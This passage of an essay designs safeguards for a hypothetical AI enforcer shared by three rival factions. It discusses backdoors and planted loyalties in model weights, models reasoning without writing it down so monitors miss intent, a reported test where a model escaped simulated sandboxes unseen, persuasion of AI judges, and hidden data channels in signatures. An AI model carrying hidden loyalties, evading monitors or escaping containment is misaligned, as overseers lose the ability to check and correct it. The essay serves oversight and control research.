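The factions can use the same idea against a loyalty to a name. There are six ways to assign the names A, B and C to the three factions. The enforcer can rule on each request under all six, with the names changed in both the charter and the request, and the majority decides. The outcome then can't depend on the names, whatever the weights contain. A model that always favoured "A" would help the real A in only two of the six versions. Ties would go to the tribunal. The day's hundred judgement calls would become 600 rulings, which one copy of the model could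 finish in under six hours.

This lets C prove, without inspecting the model's internals, that the enforcer never does one narrow kind of thing. The enforcer could still favour whoever runs the oil terminals, or whoever files a request containing a trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) consider two other remedies. Adding random noise to each input can stop a trigger from working, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. Further training might erase a backdoor, but they show how to build signature-based ones that survive it.

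### What formal verification can handle

The factions can prove that a few thousand lines of ordinary code are correct, and in principle they could do the same for a neural network. One method calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can output. Suppose the inputs x and y both lie between 0 and 1. One neuron computes x − y, another computes y − x, and each replaces a negative result with 0. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that their sum lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two outputs can't both be positive. These overestimates grow from layer to layer until the range is too wide to prove anything. An exact method would consider x > y and y > x separately, but every neuron can double the number of cases.

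In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used an improved exact method to prove, for instance, how the networks in a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft would respond across whole ranges of speeds and distances. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. Later programs can handle much larger networks if the claim to be proved is narrower. The annual competition for these programs includes VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the claims about it concern small changes to a single picture.

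The enforcer might have 671 billion weights, like DeepSeek's V3, and C's claim covers every possible request. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues showed how to prove a minimum accuracy for tiny one-layer transformers, the type of network that language models use, when the task is to pick the largest of a few numbers. No published proof about a working language model comes close to what C needs.

Faster computers may not make it possible to verify a model by inspecting its weights. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's output, then each sound classifier has a corrupt counterpart that looks the same, but a small change to any input flips its answer. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) conclude that no efficient program could tell the two apart, so none could certify the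 sound one from its weights alone. Factions that supervised the training would have information that such a program lacks.

### Reading the written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an inspector can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to catch an intent to misbehave. It would be the easiest inspection for the factions to carry out, but it works only if the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach a ruling and can't control what that writing reveals.

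Both conditions are weakening. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on tests of models before their release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties inspectors depend on are weakening faster than the team had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

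The institute also asked models to escape from simulated computer sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model's safeguards were off, and it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their written reasoning. That November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined how this could change. Models that predict text better after pretraining, and models with certain architectural changes, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase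 control over what the written reasoning contains. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that every leading laboratory should publish how closely these two trends go together in its own models.

An AI enforcer can probably reach a slanted ruling more easily than it can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a leading model could decide in favor of faction A before writing any reasoning. The factions can measure how much the enforcer depends on written reasoning by having it rule on 1,000 hard cases with and without it. If it does about as well without written reasoning, that reasoning is weak evidence of how it decides. The factions might then prefer an older model that needs to write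 out its reasoning, and accept more honest mistakes.

Training could also make the model's written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own answer. It helped in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model gets no practice in fooling one. The factions could add this stage to their joint training run, although a model with a deliberately planted loyalty would be a harder case than those three.

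### An AI that analyses every part

More capable AI might eventually inspect models in ways that humans can't. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if developers designed a system to be readable from the start, supervisors might understand how it would act across a wide class of situations. Other AI systems could also watch its internal activity for signs that it doubted its principles.

Inspecting blocks of weights one at a time looks affordable. At ten cents per million fragments, an AI analyst could divide 671 billion weights into 671,000 blocks of a million each and write 100,000 fragments about every block for about $6,700. But a loyalty could depend on how blocks interact. Writing 1,000 fragments about each pair of blocks would cost about $22 million, and doing the same for every group of three would cost about $5 trillion. A good analyst would follow only the connections that carry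 a strong signal, which is much cheaper but could miss a loyalty that an attacker had spread thinly.

The analyst must also be trustworthy, and any AI that C used to check it would raise the same doubt. But this is a problem only when the analyst finds no backdoor. If it reports one, it can supply the input that triggers the backdoor, and every faction can run that input on its own computer, so even a dishonest analyst's report would be useful. Factions can't check an all-clear this way, so each should use its own analyst, and any demonstrated backdoor should block the enforcer.

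A mathematical proof would end the regress, because C could check it without trusting whoever found it. Until proofs can cover a model of useful size, C has to judge an all-clear by the analyst's record. To test the analyst, C's engineers could plant loyalties in fifty of a hundred copies of a similar model, without saying which ones, and count how many of the fifty it identifies and how many clean copies it accuses. That would measure the analyst's skill only against loyalties that C's engineers could think of, and A's engineers may have thought of others.

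## Evidence, updates and shutdown while in operation

An enforcer that passed every test and inspection could still rule wrongly if given false evidence, and its correct rulings would be useless to C if A could ignore them. The factions will also have to replace the model from time to time, and each new model will have no track record.

### Sensors on a rival's territory

C needs a meter at A's oil terminal that A can't falsify, and A needs to know that the meter reports oil and nothing else. Gustavus Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on the same problem for nearly two decades. To enforce a ban on nuclear tests, one country (the monitor) would place seismometers on the territory of another (the host). The monitor feared that the host would alter the readings, and the host wouldn't accept encrypted messages because they might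 contain other information. The solution was to leave the readings unencrypted and have the device sign them.

According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the device also had to create its own signing key after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise, a country could disown an embarrassing reading by claiming that an official had defected and forged the signature. The sensors sat in a steel tube in a drill hole filled with concrete, so they would register most attempts to tamper with them.

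Simmons then found that the signature could carry a hidden message. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, dates this discovery to 1978, when the United States was considering a plan to move 100 missiles around among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit every silo. A Soviet device in each silo would sign a report of whether the silo held a missile, and nothing else. But ten extra bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so a device that could hide them in its signature would reveal to Moscow which silos to target. According to Simmons, the plan was abandoned because of its cost. He wrote his account about twenty years later, and ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports a reader's doubts about the treaty details.

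*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the trick with a message that has two valid signatures. Either one passes the host's check, but the choice between them conveys one bit. Many signature methods allow an enormous number of valid signatures for the same message. In a Schnorr signature, k + c × s, the device can use its hidden message as k instead of a random number. On the eleven-hour clock, with a key of 7 and c = 4, a device that wants to report the number 5 uses k = 5 and gets 33, which counts as 0. An accomplice who knows the key subtracts 28 from 0 and gets 5. If the accomplice doesn't know the key, the device can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match its hidden message, which takes about 1,000 tries.

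A meter that B built and that signs once a minute could leak 14,400 bits (1.8 kilobytes) a day by trial and error. If B knew the key, the meter could leak about 45 kilobytes a day, or about twenty pages of text.

The factions can close this channel with a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, such as the standard deterministic form of RSA. Alternatively, a second party can help create each signature so that the device can't choose the random part alone, as *True2F* (2018) proposes for the security keys that people use to log in to websites. Requiring the device to calculate the random part from the message isn't enough, because nobody without the key can check that it did. *Subliminal channels in high-speed signatures* (Hartl, 2018) describes hidden channels in EdDSA, which uses such a rule. RSA isn't secure against quantum computers, and ML-DSA, which is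 designed to resist them, lets the signer make random choices, so a fifty-year charter would probably need joint signing.

*True2F* calculates that a device can also leak about log₂(T + 1) bits over T uses by refusing to answer. A silo sensor that failed once in 1,023 readings could thus reveal a ten-bit address through the timing of that failure. The factions should have meters report on a fixed schedule and replace any meter that misses a reading.

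To prevent forgery, Simmons proposed linking several authentication channels, one from each party. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* explains that each party then has to trust only the part it contributed, and that nobody can forge data undetectably unless all the parties collude. A terminal meter could contain three signing chips, one from each faction, and the enforcer would count a reading only if it had all three signatures. If A's chip failed whenever exports rose, the enforcer could assume the highest monthly figure of the past year until inspectors replaced the chip. Other gaps in the record need a similar rule, so that nobody profits from a failure they could have caused.

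Simmons's method protects the data after measurement. It can't show that all the oil went through the meter, and it's easier to route oil around a meter than to keep seismic waves from reaching a sensor.

### Forged records and skilled advocates

Payment records are fairly easy to protect. The enforcer can refuse any bank statement that a faction uploads and accept only messages that the buyer's bank and the seller's bank have both signed.

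Video is harder to authenticate. Canon (2026) sells news organisations a system in which two of its cameras attach signed records to pictures when they are taken, using the C2PA industry standard. Nikon added a similar feature to its Z6 III camera in August 2025 but had to suspend it within weeks. A photographer, Adam Horshack, had used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon revoked the certificates, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the usual checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so the forged pictures still passed. The enforcer should refuse evidence whenever it can't confirm that the certificate is still valid.

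A real camera can also film a staged riot, so the enforcer has to check a video against other facts. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) describes a California case in which a judge suspected that several exhibits, including a video of a witness, were AI-generated. The plaintiffs replied that an iPhone 6 Plus had recorded the evidence. According to EDRM, the judge pointed out that Apple's AI features need a much newer phone, and she ended the case. C should likewise be able to ask which device made a recording and inspect that device.

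A faction can also sway the model without forging anything. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), 20 model set-ups judged 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote the arguments. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so a judge who looked only at the merits would have let each win half the time. Depending on the judge, stronger advocates typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of cases, and the strongest won between 63 and over 90 per cent of cases against the weakest. Showing advocates the real lawyers' arguments made little difference, so the weaker ones did not lose just because they had missed a point.

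The larger commercial models were among the harder ones to persuade. A small model with minimal reasoning was even harder, but a judge can also resist persuasion because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that models grading answers gave flawed ones higher marks when the text included persuasive phrases, and that combining several persuasion techniques strengthened the effect.

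If 20 of the day's 100 judgement calls were close disputes between A and C, a stronger advocate at those average rates would win 12 to 14 of them for A instead of 10, without anyone breaking a rule. The factions could remove most of this advantage by having one agreed model write the arguments for both sides from the facts each side files. Witnesses could answer written questions from all three factions instead of submitting polished statements. Coached witnesses can still lie, so the factions would want a human to question them in cases involving large sums or military matters.

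### Locks that need a signature

A ruling binds A only if A can't use the money or the weapons without the enforcer's signature. Permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, are the best-known precedent. Around 1960, American officials visiting allied airfields found aircraft armed with American nuclear weapons, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and one young sentry on guard. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons.

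Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, infers from public sources that the code lock on a nuclear weapon interrupts the high-voltage supply to the detonators. A tamper-resistant skin surrounds the lock, and entering too many wrong codes permanently disables the weapon. He concludes that a designer should find the one step that every use requires and block it.

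For oil revenue, that path is the central bank's ledger. An enforcer can control a tank through its ignition and firing computer, but a rifle has nothing comparable. It could therefore control the oil account firmly, heavy weapons fairly well and infantry hardly at all. C shouldn't disband its infantry just because A's tanks have locks.

A mechanic who unlocks one tank to change its battery must not learn how to unlock the others. The factions can derive each tank's code by hashing a master key together with the tank's serial number. Reversing the hash is infeasible, so one tank's code does not reveal the master key.

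The American military resisted the locks, partly because it feared they would make weapons unreliable. *Nuclear Command and Control* cites the former launch officer Bruce Blair, who said that Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at 00000000 until 1977, though others say only one of the codes was set this way. B and C should therefore test A's locks themselves, by giving false orders to tanks they pick at random.

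Engineers also have to decide what a lock does when no valid signature arrives. It can fail open and release, as an electric fire door does, or fail closed and stay locked, as a nuclear weapon does without its code. Failing closed makes sense when a wrong use is far worse than a missed one. For an enforcer, the right choice depends on who would benefit from an outage.

| Resource | What happens without a ruling | Who might cause an outage on purpose |
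|---|---|---|
| Regular oil shares | The bank's simple program keeps paying 40/30/30 | Nobody gains |
| Disputed payments | The money waits in a separate account and earns interest for the winner | The side that expects to lose, but it gains only time |
| Emergency powers | They lapse on day 30 unless officials from two factions renew them by hand | Whoever opposes the emergency |
| Heavy weapons | They stay locked unless officers on site agree to release them | A foreign attacker |

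### An emergency order during an outage

At 2 a.m. both links between the capital and the other regions fail. Twenty minutes later, a tank depot near the capital receives a radio report that a foreign army has crossed the border and an order to release 40 tanks to A's brigade. The order carries signatures from both A's machine and B's.

The lock rejects the order because every order must include a random number that the lock issued that day. B's signature covers an old number, so somebody has copied the signature from last month's exercise. That looks like a coup, but A's officers might also have tried it in desperation during a real invasion, because an invader would cut the cables too.

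If the lock opened by itself after an hour without contact, A could open it by cutting the cables and waiting. But if it could never open without the network, a foreign army could disable the country's tanks by cutting the cables. Britain faced a similar choice with its missile submarines. Under the American system, a commander might be unable to arm his weapons if the president and all his successors were dead. British submarines instead carry the arming material in safes the officers control, with a letter from the prime minister on when to use the missiles.

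Each faction could station an officer at the depot with his own code, and any two codes would open the lock. Sealed instructions, agreed in advance, would allow the officers to release tanks to defend the border but not to enter another faction's region. The lock can't enforce that limit, so faction C's officer needs his own radio to warn C if the tanks head for its region. The release should lapse after 72 hours unless the enforcer confirms it.

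The officers would have to decide whether the invasion was real. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five, and he waited until other evidence showed that the alarm was false. An officer at the depot could similarly check the alarm by asking his own faction's border posts what they could see.

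If A's soldiers held B's officer at gunpoint, he could enter wrong codes until the lock disabled itself. A lock that allows ten tries at a six-digit code gives a guesser one chance in 100,000. But a disabled lock would also keep the tanks out of a real war, and A and B's officers could still open the depot together against C's wishes. The Soviet Union turned down American locks in 1971 because it preferred people watching other people, and it gave the army, the KGB and a political officer joint control of its weapons. The factions' depot would combine a lock with something close to the Soviet system.

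### Replacing the model

Retraining cancels most of the earlier evidence about an enforcer. The new weights have a new hash, so the name exchanges, audits and training records all concern a model that is no longer running. Proofs about the ordinary code remain valid if nobody has changed it. The factions could replace a model as follows:

1. A faction proposes the change and publishes its reason, the training data and the rulings it expects to come out differently.
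2. The factions train the new version jointly, starting from the signed weights of the old one.
3. For 60 days both versions rule on every live judgement call, about 6,000 in all. Only the old version's rulings count, and neither model receives any sign of which version it is.
4. The tribunal reads every case in which the two versions disagree, without knowing which version gave which ruling.
5. The factions repeat the name exchange with unused sealed cases, and each repeats its own inspection of the weights.
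6. All three factions sign the new hash, as for any amendment.
7. The old version stays installed and ready for 90 days.

Suppose the old and new versions disagree in 90 cases. Sixty concern the clause that the update was meant to fix, and nobody can explain the other 30. If A does better under the new version in 22 of those 30 and worse in eight, C should refuse to sign until somebody finds the cause, because an update with no bias for or against A would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in 60.

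Two factions should be enough to restore the old version, since all three have already approved it. However, A and B could use this power to bring back a flaw they knew how to exploit. If an update repairs a security flaw, the factions should immediately remove the old version from the approved list and fall back on the bank's simple program and the tribunal.

The factions must also correct what the withdrawn version did. If it ran for ten days, one copy of the previous version could redo its 1,000 judgement calls in about nine hours. The tribunal would settle the cases where the two versions disagree, and the bank would adjust later payments. Nobody can undo an order to move troops that way, so the new version's military rulings should need a human countersignature for the first 90 days.

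### Asking the original version

A model can also change without an update if it keeps learning while in use. Finnveden and colleagues point out that perfect copying doesn't prevent this, because the change would come from processing new information correctly. If an AI system's values are a mixture of habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, learning new facts might shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems to a well-tested state as often as the work allows. For new or important questions, an institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution meant.

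The enforcer can reset after every ruling, because each request is a separate case, but its archive of past rulings still grows and can shift its judgement without any visible fault. Suppose the tribunal's first precedent is that a river level of six metres counts as a flood emergency. A year later the enforcer accepts 5.8 metres because the forecast is bad, and the year after that it cites this ruling to accept 5.6. After ten such steps it accepts four metres, although no ruling went more than 20 centimetres beyond the one before. The original version, with only the original precedents, would refuse four metres.

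But the original might be wrong. The country may have built a town on the flood plain in those ten years, and four metres may now be dangerous. Somebody has to brief the original about the town, and whoever does so could decide the case. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies different summaries, with the evidence in a different order, and treating disagreement as a warning. Each of the three factions could write a briefing, and six copies could each read all three in a different order. If all six agreed, the ruling would stand, and otherwise the tribunal would decide. Agreement would be weak evidence if all three briefings left out the same fact.

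Changes in the meaning of words are harder to handle. The charter protects commanders from dismissal, but if brigades become fleets of drones, it may be unclear who the commander is. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and also that a short summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. One of their methods is to keep the system away from information that unsettles its judgement and choose a safe but inferior option instead. That might work for enforcing a ban on a weapon, but an enforcer that has to divide a country's income for fifty years can't avoid new facts for long.

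Reloading the original would also restore any loyalty hidden in it, so the method guards only against later drift. Finnveden and colleagues add that frequent resets would raise serious ethical problems if the AI systems had interests.

### Expiry, drills and stopping

An expiry date gives the factions a regular chance to reconsider the enforcer, its chips and its cryptography, but it also weakens the agreement as the date approaches. If A knows that the enforcer will stop on 31 December and that nobody can punish A afterwards, A has little reason to comply in December. B and C can foresee this, so they may start to rearm in November. The factions can reduce this risk by holding each side's deposit for a year after the enforcer stops and by starting renewal talks two years before it does. They should also avoid expiry dates when one of them will be unusually strong, such as the month after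 an election.

Backup arrangements may fail if nobody has practised them. American nuclear forces hold inspections without notice, and staff may have to resit their examinations at any hour of the day or night. Once a quarter, the factions could stop the enforcer for two hours, run the payments on the bank's simple program and bring the old version back into service. Once a year, they could cut the links to a depot and see whether the officers followed their instructions. A could use a drill as cover for a real attack, so the date should be drawn at random, and B and C should keep their troops on alert during the drill.

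The factions should be able to stop the enforcer by making the bank and the depots reject its key, without relying on the model's cooperation or on A's technicians to switch off a machine in A's capital. A running copy could still write rulings, but the bank and the depots would not act on them. Nikon's trouble shows that cancelling a key does nothing if the locks don't check whether it has been cancelled. A lock that has lost its connection can't check, so each lock should accept the enforcer's key for only 24 hours after the factions last confirmed it. A depot that was cut off for longer would rely on its three officers.

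Permanently shutting down the enforcer should require all three factions to agree, or else A and B could abolish it to rob C. The charter should also state that after the shutdown the bank keeps paying 40/30/30 for a year, the commanders keep their posts and the tribunal hears disputes. The factions would then destroy their shares of the signing key in front of one another. They should keep the encrypted weights until the last appeal is over, because C may need to rerun an old ruling to show that it was wrong.
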